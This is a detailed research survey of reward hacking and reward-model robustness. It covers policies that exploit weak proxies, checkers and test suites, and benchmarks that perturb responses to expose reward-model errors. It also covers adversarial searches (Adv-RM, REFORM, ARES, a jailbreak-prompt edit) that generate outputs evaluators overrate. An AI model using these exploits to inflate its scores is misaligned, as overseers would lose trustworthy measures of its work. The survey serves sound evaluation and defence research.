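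With Skywork, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the higher score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% survived rewording, but it doesn't reflect better mathematics, because accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

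The experiment is also limited because the policy could solve almost none of these problems at the start, so it had little gold reward to lose. The 2024 competition has only 30 problems across its two papers, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem. The runs show that these proxies can approach their maximum while the gold reward is close to zero, but a stronger policy might first gain accuracy and then lose it.

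### Legal questions with a yes-or-no answer

*Better Call Reward* uses a cruder proxy, a formula that counts citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. Each count is measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average and capped at three. Nothing in the formula depends on the answer. The gold reward comes from the labels of 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests. A correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0.

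The researchers trained an 8B policy with GRPO. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90% to 10.9%.

The average true reward fell only slightly during this collapse, from +0.10 to about +0.04, because a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and a missing answer 0. Before training, 50% of responses were right and 40% were wrong. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong. A gold reward that scored missing answers as wrong would have fallen sharply. The size of the gap therefore depends on how the researcher turns labels into a score, even when the labels are exact.

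The study tracks the gap in two ways. One is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of training responses, which ended at −0.02. The other is the Regret Gap mentioned earlier, which has this formula:

Regret Gap = rise in proxy reward − c × rise in true reward

The constant c puts the two rewards on one scale. The researchers fitted it on the first tenth of training, assuming that both rewards move together during that period. This assumption is doubtful because, in their own checkpoints, the proxy rose between steps 15 and 45 of 476 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The final Regret Gap of 1.097 is therefore less reliable than the separate curves for the two rewards.

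Those early checkpoints were tested on a split of only 84 questions, too few for some of the study's research questions. On that split, accuracy on the questions the policy still answered fell from 54% to 20%, but the 20% is one correct answer out of only five given. On the 320 questions, it rose from 56% to 66%, based on about 35 answers. Neither result shows whether the policy lost legal skill or only stopped answering.

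It is also unclear why the policy stopped answering. The researchers asked for the answer at the end of each response and cut responses off at 256 tokens, but the proxy rewarded responses longer than that. The policy filled the available space, so the cut-off may have removed answers that it would have given. Evaluating the same policy with a higher limit would show whether it answers when it has more room. The study also used only one random seed.

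### Training that rarely separates the proxy from the goal

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when training uses the true reward. If a mouse in a simulated maze always finds cheese in the top-left corner, rewarding it for reaching the cheese also rewards it for going to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied how often training must include situations that distinguish two such goals for a policy to learn the right one.

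A *level* is one configuration of the environment. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal gets a true return more than C below the best possible. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment. The dangerous case has α near 0 and β near 1.

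Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy, which can then lose more than βC in deployment. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.45 in deployment.

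A test set drawn from the training distribution has the same weakness. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, a random sample of 1,000 levels has about a 1% chance of containing at least one.

The proposed remedy is to train on levels chosen by an adversary, a program that searches for levels with high regret (return lost against the best attainable). The adversary doesn't need to be given the proxy goal. If the mouse ignores the cheese, regret is high wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selects those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also achieves a return within ε of the best on any distribution over the same levels. The proof assumes the policy can observe the whole level and the adversary is perfect.

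The researchers tested this in three grid worlds, where the mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the corner, reach cheese that usually lay on a dish, or collect keys to open chests. In the keys world, most training levels had few keys and many chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The distinguishing levels had many keys and few chests. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as reference points, and tested every policy on distinguishing levels.

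With levels drawn at random, policies pursued the wrong goal in the corner and keys worlds until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing, while in the dish world 1% was enough to prevent this. The adversaries did better in most settings. In the corner world, every adversary tested prevented the failure at 1%. The best adversary kept a collection of high-regret levels, made random edits to them, and used an exact calculation of the best attainable return. It prevented the failure in all three worlds at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one level in 100,000.

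Most adversaries failed when distinguishing levels were too rare to find. When the training distribution contained none, the editing adversary succeeded only in a variant whose edits could create them. In the keys world, the editing adversary did worse than random sampling when it had to estimate regret instead of calculating it exactly. It estimated the best attainable return from the highest return seen so far. Policies rarely achieved high returns on distinguishing levels by chance, so its regret estimates for those levels were too low.

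### When the exact check is wrong

In practice, an "exact" check is a program that makes errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checks used as training rewards. When rule-based checkers of mathematical answers err, they mostly reject correct answers, such as 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. Even a formal proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

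Test suites for code often err in the other direction, and *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found some that accept wrong fixes to software. A checker can also test the wrong property exactly. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), policies had to infer a logical rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether their output gave the right labels. Training against this checker led policies to stop looking for a rule. A stricter checker, which also required the output to work on logically equivalent versions of the task, eliminated the shortcut.

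Rewarding a model for passing an incomplete set of tests doesn't always damage training, even when those tests overstate the gold reward. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5B model on 250 short Python problems. One group of runs earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other by passing about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But when both groups were scored on new problems with the larger suite, they differed by only 0.20 points, and the 95% upper bound on the advantage of training with the larger suite was 0.75 points.

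Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. Only about 48% were verifiably wrong, so treating the larger suite as an exact gold reward would overstate how often wrong programs were rewarded. The wrong programs also did not become more common over 400 training steps, so the policy apparently wasn't learning to exploit the weak tests. A larger model or longer training might give a different result.

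### Objectives without an exact check

Exact checks let researchers insert a known error into a correct reward and observe its effect. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. Random errors can do much less harm. In another experiment, flipping the rewards of 40% of questions reduced a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although a different model collapsed at 30%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) applies the same approach to the steps of a solution, degrading a perfect check to trace damage to a specific flaw.

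The general lesson is that a proxy's average error matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the proxy's errors. This plausibly carries over to open conversation, because the mechanism requires only a proxy that reliably overrates some kind of response and a policy that sometimes produces it. The numbers are less likely to carry over, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

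The regret-seeking adversary is also hard to transfer because it needs the true reward for each response and an estimate of the best attainable reward on each prompt. Nobody can calculate the best attainable reward for a request for advice, and estimating it from past responses would risk the failure seen in the keys world.

Without an exact check, it is also harder to tell whether a scorer applied its instructions badly or the instructions were incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a strong judge model scored responses against a written list of criteria. The judge did not credit criteria wrongly more often as training went on, yet other judges without the list preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. If the list omits something people want, a more accurate judge would not fix the problem.

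## Test sets made by shifting prompts and rewording responses

When no exact check exists, researchers can avoid paying for new human judgments by editing already labeled pairs in ways that preserve the label. If a reward model's ranking of a pair changes after such an edit, the model must be wrong about one of the two versions.

### How an old label covers a new pair

The researcher starts with a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and chooses a label-preserving edit, such as adding spaces around punctuation. The researcher applies the edit, checks that the meaning is unchanged, and scores the original and edited pairs with the same reward model. Because each edited pair is compared with its own original, differences in difficulty between items cancel out, and any change in which response scores higher comes from the edit.

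A strict test requires every score to stay about the same after an edit. A weaker test requires only that the ranking stay the same, so if r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻) before the edit, it should also hold afterward. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses the weaker test because few edits leave quality exactly unchanged. For example, putting quotation marks around an answer keeps its meaning but arguably makes it look worse, which could justify a lower score. If both answers get quotation marks, though, their ranking should stay the same.

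Editing existing prompts and responses can't produce every kind of shift. Testing a reward model on a new domain or user group requires new responses and someone qualified to judge them, because a label for responses about holiday plans can't be reused for responses about tax law. A fall in accuracy is also harder to interpret on new items than on edited ones, since the new items may be harder or the labellers may disagree more often.

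Machine translation falls between shifting prompts and rewording responses. It tests a new language while reusing the original labels, but English prompts translated into French may differ from what French speakers would ask.

### Accuracy and calibration under translation

In their early translation experiment, LeVine and colleagues found that shifting the responses reduced accuracy more than shifting the prompts did.

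They also measured *calibration*, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. A reward model's confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability of the response it prefers. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%. The researchers sorted the pairs into ten confidence bands and averaged the difference between mean confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of pairs. This calibration error was 14.5% on the English originals, 10.8% with translated prompts, 20.0% with translated responses and 19.8% with both translated. With translated responses, the reward model was wrong more often and too confident.

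The researchers varied the size of the shift by randomly changing words in the responses. When they changed a few words, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. But a reward model that guesses with 50% confidence is also perfectly calibrated, and it is useless for choosing between responses. Translation had effects similar to changing about 15% of the words.

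LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect shifted inputs from the two scores alone, using −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), which is high when both scores are low. This measure ranked a pair with translated responses as more unusual than an English pair 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 63% for translated prompts. The method is weakly justified because scores have no fixed zero and Bradley–Terry training does not ensure that unfamiliar text gets low scores.

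### Twenty-eight edits

Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a public collection of labelled pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The transformations form three families:

| Family | Examples | Basis for keeping the label |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Ten quotation marks on each side of a text; a random web link at the end; a prompt with every letter shifted 13 places | Hand-written templates |
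| Naturalistic | A paraphrase by Llama 3 70B; five rounds of translation into Spanish and back; typing errors | For some edits, a minimum similarity to the original |
| Domain-targeted | Shorter variable names in code; exchanged answer formats in mathematics; a jailbreak prompt before a harmful request | Features of the task, such as what a program does |

In one mathematics item, the task is to find angle B of a triangle ABC inscribed in a circle, where AB is a diameter and angle A is 14°. In the preferred response, the angle at C must be 90°, which leaves 76° for B. The rejected response places the right angle at B and answers 90°.

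In every RewardBench mathematics item, the preferred response's answer is in a LaTeX box and the rejected response's answer is under a heading that reads "Answer". A reward model could therefore rank every pair correctly from the box alone. The Swap Format edit exchanges the two formats without changing the reasoning or answers.

Suppose a reward model scores the correct response 2.0 and the incorrect one 0.5, but scores them 1.1 and 1.4 after both are edited. Its confidence in the correct response falls from σ(1.5), or 82%, to σ(−0.3), or 43%, so it ranks the pair correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it. The drop in ranking accuracy is the share of all pairs ranked correctly before editing minus the share ranked correctly afterward.

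Swap Format could lower a reward model's accuracy on mathematics from over 95% to 73%, so it reversed the verdict on at least 22% of items. A model that still reaches 73% is responding to more than the format, but its original score greatly overstated how well it judges mathematics.

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, seven that output scores and three that name the better response. Large and small models of both types lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. The scoring model that was most accurate on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations, so the original benchmark may not identify the best reward model. Some edits barely affected the rankings but changed the scores drastically, which could destabilise reinforcement learning. None of the edits targets a specific reward model, and Wu and colleagues expect edits found by searching against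 one to do more damage.

### When an edit changes the label

The main objection to these tests is that an edit may change which response is better. Making the same edit to both responses answers this well when the edit adds quotation marks or extra spaces, which should harm both equally. It is a weaker answer for random edits, because deleting one word from each response might remove an "and" from one and a "not" from the other.

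Some transformations deliberately treat the two responses differently. One adds the comment "bad" after every line of the preferred code and "good" after every line of the rejected code. This doesn't change how the programs behave, but a reviewer could reasonably mark down code with misleading comments, so Wu and colleagues include a variant that adds "bad" to both. They also can't strictly guarantee that their paraphrases are equivalent to the originals, although they found them reasonable in small manual checks.

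A rough calculation shows how much this objection could explain. Suppose a share q of the edited pairs no longer has a clear winner, and the reward model agrees with the old label on half of those pairs. If its accuracy on the original pairs was a, its measured accuracy falls by q(a − ½), even if the edits don't affect its accuracy on the remaining pairs.

For Swap Format, a loss of 22 points from 95% would require 49% of the labels to fail, which is implausible because every answer stays the same. In another of their experiments, paraphrasing lowered a reward model's accuracy on reasoning by 4.9 points from 86.6%, and a failure of 13% of the labels would explain that drop. The objection is therefore unlikely to explain large drops from format changes, but it could explain small drops from paraphrasing.

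### Training a reward model to ignore paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. For a response y with a human rating s and a paraphrase ỹ, they minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term fits the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the two scores. They set α to 10 and compared this method with standard training and with training that treats each paraphrase as an extra example with the same rating.

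| RewardBench subset | Standard: original → edited accuracy | Paraphrase penalty: original → edited accuracy | Drop: standard / extra examples / penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% | 15.3 / 12.2 / 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% | 16.6 / 12.9 / 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% | 9.2 / 7.2 / 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 / 18.2 / 15.8 |

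The penalty roughly halved the drop on Chat and Chat Hard, but a smaller drop can also come from lower accuracy on the originals. On Chat Hard, accuracy fell by 4.2 points on the originals and rose by 3.6 on the edited items, so more than half of the reduction in the drop came from lower accuracy on the originals. On Safety, the penalised model was less accurate on both versions. A reward model that guesses at random has no drop, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret without both accuracies.

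Training only on paraphrases made the reward model more robust to other edits. On Chat Hard, the average drop under those edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. But the drop under paraphrasing itself hardly changed on Chat Hard, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and it rose on Reasoning from 4.9 to 5.5. Some paraphrases may have changed the correct labels, which would leave a drop that no reward model training could remove.

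### Testing for a consistent loss of confidence

Accuracy drops only when an edit changes which response the reward model scores higher, so it doesn't measure smaller losses of confidence. On a small test set, a drop may also be due to chance. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the reward model's confidence in the preferred response before and after each edit.

Take the triangle item and three others, again with invented numbers:

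| Item | Confidence before | Confidence after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.02 |

Accuracy falls from four out of four to three out of four. The average loss of confidence is 0.11. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the losses, 0.19, gives an *effect size* of 0.58.

We can check whether chance could explain this by assuming that the edit has no systematic effect. Each item's "before" and "after" values could then equally have been swapped, which would reverse the sign of its loss. Of the 16 possible combinations of signs for four items, three give an average loss of at least 0.11. The probability of a loss this large by chance is therefore 3/16, or 19%, so a fall of 25 points in accuracy is weak evidence here. On larger sets, the method samples random combinations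 of signs instead of listing them all.

Zang and colleagues judge a reward model unsuitable for an edit only if the loss is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a chosen tolerance. They also correct for the number of tests, because ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

An audit of 26 reward models used five edits to prompts and five to responses. On chat items, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms lowered that of 20. Extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt affected only three. LeVine and colleagues also found that shifting responses did more harm than shifting prompts, but in this audit the edits to responses were more substantial than most of the edits to prompts.

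The lack of a significant result doesn't show that a reward model is robust. The audit marked an effect size of 0.109 for synonyms as significant on one model, but not an effect size of 0.192 on another. The correction for multiple tests probably explains this, because it adjusts the threshold according to the other results. The test also detects only losses of confidence. Adding Markdown structure to the responses raised one Skywork model's confidence, with an effect size of −0.489. The test doesn't count this sensitivity to format against the model, but a policy might learn to exploit it.

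The results and discussion in Zang and colleagues' paper indicate that reward models were less vulnerable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, although a heading in the paper states the reverse. In the training experiment by Wu and colleagues, the reasoning items had the largest drops. That test included edits aimed at mathematics and code, whereas Zang and colleagues used general ones, so neither study settles which domain is the most fragile.

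### Prompts that make a different response right

A reward model that ignores the prompt can pass a test that edits the prompt but leaves the correct response the same. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) keeps the responses fixed and changes which one the prompt calls for, so a model that ignores the prompt can't pass.

Each of the 1,097 items starts with a task from a public data set and four responses in different styles. The styles vary along five scales, such as formality and conciseness, with five levels each. Any two responses to the same task differ by at least eight levels in total across the scales. A language model then takes all four responses as input and writes one prompt to suit each. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation to teenagers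 at a community safety workshop. Two paraphrases of each prompt bring the total to twelve prompts per item.

Zhou and Li report three measures:

- **Pairwise accuracy** is the share of comparisons in which the intended response beats one alternative. Chance is 50%.
- **Best-of-four accuracy** is the share of prompts for which the intended response beats all three alternatives. Chance is 25%.
- **Consistency** is the share of cases in which all three wordings of a prompt produce the same ranking of the four responses. Random rankings would agree about 0.2% of the time.

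Consistency means little on its own, because a reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time. Its consistency would be 100%, but its accuracy on the other two measures would be no better than chance.

Of the 24 configurations tested, an 8B Skywork model had the highest pairwise accuracy (69.97%), and Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four responses at once, had the highest best-of-four accuracy (49.27%). The two were within 0.2 points of each other on both measures, but Skywork's consistency was 57.95% and Qwen's was 16.34%.

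The items have no human labels. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, two other models reviewed them, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then inspected a random 20% of the data. A low score may therefore partly reflect differences from the models' judgments about which style fits a prompt. Zhou and Li note that the results might differ with prompts and responses written by people.

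### Edits to chains of reasoning

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, applied label-preserving edits to process reward models. One of their examples calculates a = 2 × 3 = 6, then b = 5 − 1 = 4, and then a + b = 10. They edit such chains in three ways:

- **Padding** inserts restatements, such as a sentence noting that a now has a value.
- **Reordering** swaps steps that don't depend on each other, here the calculations of a and b.
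- **Confidence phrases** put words such as "clearly" or "by definition" before the steps.

The final answer stays at 10 in every version. The researchers measure the share of chains whose score rises by more than 10% (the *score-inflation rate*) and the loss of correlation between scores and correctness. The two don't always rise together. If every chain gains the same amount, scores rise but still distinguish right from wrong equally well. An edit that only shuffles the scores lowers the correlation without raising the average score.

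Padding can raise a score through simple arithmetic when the score of a chain is the average of its steps. If a chain has k steps with an average score of r̄, and m inserted steps average r_new, the score changes by

(m/(k + m)) × (r_new − r̄),

assuming the scores of the original steps stay the same. With three steps averaging 0.6 and two restatements averaging 0.9, the chain's score rises from 0.60 to 0.72. This depends on the averaging rule. Tiwari and colleagues scored a Qwen model's chains by their lowest step, and under that rule an inserted step can't raise the score unless it changes how the model scores the other steps.

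The researchers built the test set by having Llama 3 70B write five chains for each of 1,000 mathematics problems and insert errors into half of them. After filtering, 4,687 chains remained.

| Process reward model | Correlation before edits | Loss from padding | Loss from reordering | Inflation rate, padding | Inflation rate, reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
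| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Confidence phrases lowered the correlation by at most 0.020. RLHFlow looks robust only because its scores had little connection with correctness to begin with.

Padding lowered Math-Shepherd's average score by 0.027 even though 22.4% of its chains gained more than 10%, so the average alone would have hidden the inflation. The inflation rate also depends on where chains start. Scores can't exceed 1, so a chain that starts above 0.91 can't gain 10%, while one that starts at 0.05 needs to gain only 0.005.

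In Shihab and colleagues' plot for Math-Shepherd, reordering raised the scores of the corrupted chains but barely moved those of the correct chains. They attribute the effect of reordering to random noise unrelated to correctness. The plot suggests a worse problem, because such noise would have affected both groups alike.

Three annotators checked 500 edited chains and judged that 3.6% of the padding edits, 11.3% of the reordering edits and 1.1% of the confidence-phrase edits were invalid, for example because a step used a quantity before it was defined. At the 11.3% rate, reordering would make about 565 of the original 5,000 chains invalid, but the researchers removed only 313 chains for any reason. Some invalid chains therefore probably remain and may exaggerate the damage from reordering.

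### Using edits to detect gaming

The studies above test reward models. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) uses edits to detect when a policy is exploiting its evaluator. The *Evaluator Stress Test* changes features such as format and separately checks that the meaning has stayed the same. If a high score depends more on format than on content, the test flags the response as gaming.

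On 1,200 human-annotated language model responses, the test had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, so about a quarter of its alarms were false and it missed about a fifth of the gaming.

Precision depends on how common gaming is. If half of the 1,200 responses involved gaming (a hypothetical share), these figures would imply that the test wrongly flagged 27% of the honest responses. If only 5% of responses involved gaming and the error rates stayed the same, 13% of the flagged responses would involve gaming.

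Akter and colleagues also report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 reinforcement learning episodes. These figures are weaker evidence for testing with edits, because an earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), attributed the same percentages on the same number of episodes to six anomaly detectors. Some of those detectors compared the proxy with the true reward, and a test based on edits is meant to work without that comparison.

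### Errors shared by both versions

Invariance tests can't detect an error that affects the original and edited versions equally. If the proxy's error is e = r − g, where g is the gold reward on the same scale, and an edit leaves g unchanged, then

r(edited) − r(original) = e(edited) − e(original).

The test misses any error that affects the original and the paraphrase equally. A reward model that adds two points for a confident false claim passes if it adds the same two points after the claim is paraphrased. A reward model that gives every response a score of 3 passes the strict version of the test perfectly.

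Researchers can catch some of these errors by adding edits that *should* change the score. *Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation* (2026) does this for programs that grade descriptions of images. It pairs each of 600 labelled descriptions with an equivalent rewording and an invalid version, such as one with the wrong action. People verify every invalid version, because someone else in the image may be performing the altered action.

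*RubricRobustness* damages answers that an automatic grader has already scored by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing language models used as judges, combines harmless and harmful edits. In a demonstration on 250 items, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected none of the inserted format violations but was much more sensitive to unmet requirements.

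These tests cover only the faults that someone thought to insert. If the original answer contains a false claim that both the labeller and the reward model missed, every edited version can contain it too, and finding it requires judging the original answer again.

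## Test sets made by adversarial search

An adversarial search, unlike a set of edited pairs, can find faults that nobody thought to test for. The researcher has to make five choices to set one up.

The *objective* is the number that the search maximises. It should be high when the proxy reward is high and the gold reward is low, as with r(x, y) − g(x, y). The adversaries that chose maze levels could calculate the true reward exactly, but a search over conversations needs a substitute for g that is quick to compute. The *search space* may consist of small edits, whole responses or prompts. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues) searches over prompts, combining topics, personas, tactics and goals to find cases where the policy behaves unsafely and the reward model fails to penalise it.

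A *constraint* keeps the inputs readable or plausible, since an unconstrained search often ends in strings that nobody would write. The *budget* is the number of candidates or the amount of computation. A longer search can only keep or increase the largest gap found, so results with different budgets are hard to compare. An *independent label*, from a source that did not guide the search, confirms that the proxy is wrong about the inputs found.

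### Adv-RM: training a policy to write overrated responses

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) uses reinforcement learning for the search. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that a target reward model r₁ overrates. A second reward model r₂ replaces the gold reward. The method assumes that two reward models' scores differ most on responses unlike their training data, and that such responses are usually bad.

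For each response, the adversarial policy earns

r₁(x, y) − λ·r₂(x, y), provided that r₁(x, y) > T(x).

Here T(x) is the average score that r₁ gives the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. A response that scores below T(x) always gets a lower reward than one that scores above it. Both reward models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The weight λ steers the search away from responses that both models score highly. Suppose r₁ and r₂ score one response 4 and 2, and another 1 and −1. The scores differ by two points in both cases, so with λ = 1 the two responses get the same search score. With λ = 10, the first gets −16 and the second gets 11. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12.

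After training, a filter keeps only responses that pass the threshold and whose value of r₁ − λ·r₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's responses. This value was almost uncorrelated with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the adversarial policy's responses. Disagreement between reward models therefore seems to be a useful warning of low quality only when it is large.

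The first test used a synthetic gold reward, a 70B Nemotron reward model from NVIDIA, which labelled the training data for 8B proxies. The two proxies r₁ and r₂ differed only in the order of their training data. An attack met the standard criterion if the proxy preferred the adversarial response to another response and the gold model preferred the other one. The strict criterion required an above-average proxy score and a gold score at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. (The paper calls this the bottom 5%, but for a normal distribution it is the bottom 2.5%.)

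On 128 test prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time by both criteria. TextFooler, an older method that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on 18.8% by the standard criterion and never by the strict one. Adv-RM made four attempts per prompt and TextFooler at least 50, but this comparison leaves out training the adversarial policy, which took about 192 hours of GPU time.

Removing the reward threshold had the largest effect, reducing the strict success rate on the training prompts from 92.9% to zero. The rate fell to 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models and to 73.3% without the filter. Without a threshold, the easiest way to raise the objective is probably to write something that both models dislike, and such a response doesn't show a failure of the proxy.

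The second test attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four people judged about 50 pairs of responses per method, without knowing which method had produced each response. Two language models judged 128 pairs, and their verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped.

| Target reward model | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
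|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The 70B model's weakness appears either severe or occasional, depending on the judge. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the same adversarial responses may also fool a language model judge, which would make the success rate measured with that judge too low. The human column therefore deserves the most weight, although it is also the least precise, since 50 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 94%.

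Adv-RM found a different weakness in each target. The Skywork model overrated responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model overrated long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model overrated text without punctuation. Adv-RM has no explicit constraint on readability, which may explain why some of the responses it finds are so strange.

### Retraining on what Adv-RM finds

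To repair a reward model, the researchers paired each adversarial response with an ordinary response to the same prompt and marked the ordinary one as preferred. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

Nobody judged these new pairs individually. If people would confirm only 79% of them, as with the 340B model, about a fifth of the added labels could be wrong or could mark one of two equally good responses as better.

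Retraining still helped. Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. In the synthetic setting, the main benefit was that gold reward fell less after its peak, which was only slightly higher. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%. Compute tripled, from 224 to 672 GPU hours.

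Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect that the pairs were too similar and that the reward model overfitted to them. Similarity is also a problem for a test set, because a hundred responses without punctuation all reveal the same weakness.

### REFORM: letting the reward model guide the decoding

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) presents REFORM, a method that doesn't need a trained adversary. REFORM builds a response token by token, using the reward model under test to choose among likely tokens. It looks for good responses that score below a known bad one and bad responses that score above a known good one.

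To find underrated good responses, the method starts with a policy trained on the preference data, on the assumption that this policy writes good responses. At each step the policy proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the method picks the one with the lowest value of

r(x, text so far + token) − α·log π(token | x, text so far).

The first term favours a low score, and the second favours fluent text. Suppose one token would bring the score to 1.0 but has a probability of 5%, while another would bring it to 2.0 and has a probability of 50%. With α = 1 the values are 4.0 and 2.7, so the method picks the likelier token. With α = 0.1 they are 1.3 and 2.1, and it picks the token with the lower score. (One version of the paper prints a plus sign before α, which would favour unlikely tokens and contradict the stated purpose.)

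To find overrated bad responses, the method trains the starting policy on the same data with every label reversed, then picks the token with the highest value of r + α·log π.

Reward models are trained on complete responses, but this search uses them to score unfinished ones. *GenARM* (2024), which proposes a reward model that scores each token, points out that these partial scores are inaccurate. This makes the search less efficient but does not produce false failures, because the method scores each complete response again before counting it as a failure.

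The main constraint on the search is its limit of five tokens. With ten or more tokens, the search found more overrated bad responses, but the text became less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang kept the limit at five to avoid training on meaningless text, so they report fewer failures than a looser search would find.

### How REFORM's failures were verified

The main experiments used 7B Mistral reward models and two data sets about harmful requests, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data and PKU BeaverTails, with 512 test examples from each. REFORM made one attempt per example and had three measures of success:

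- Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each new response, to check that it was still of the same kind as the original.
- A small language model, GPT-2, measured readability by how predictable the text was.
- The misspecification rate was the share of new responses that reversed the reward model's ranking.

The comparison methods asked a language model to change responses at random or along named attributes. They found overrated bad responses about as well as REFORM did, but mostly failed to find underrated good ones. REFORM's advantage is therefore in finding the kind of error that matters less for overoptimisation, because a policy that maximises the proxy moves towards overrated responses and only misses some good answers that the proxy underrates.

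The three measures also don't show how often a single response meets all the conditions. If, hypothetically, 80% of new responses stayed in their class and 80% reversed the ranking, the share that did both could range from 60% to 80%.

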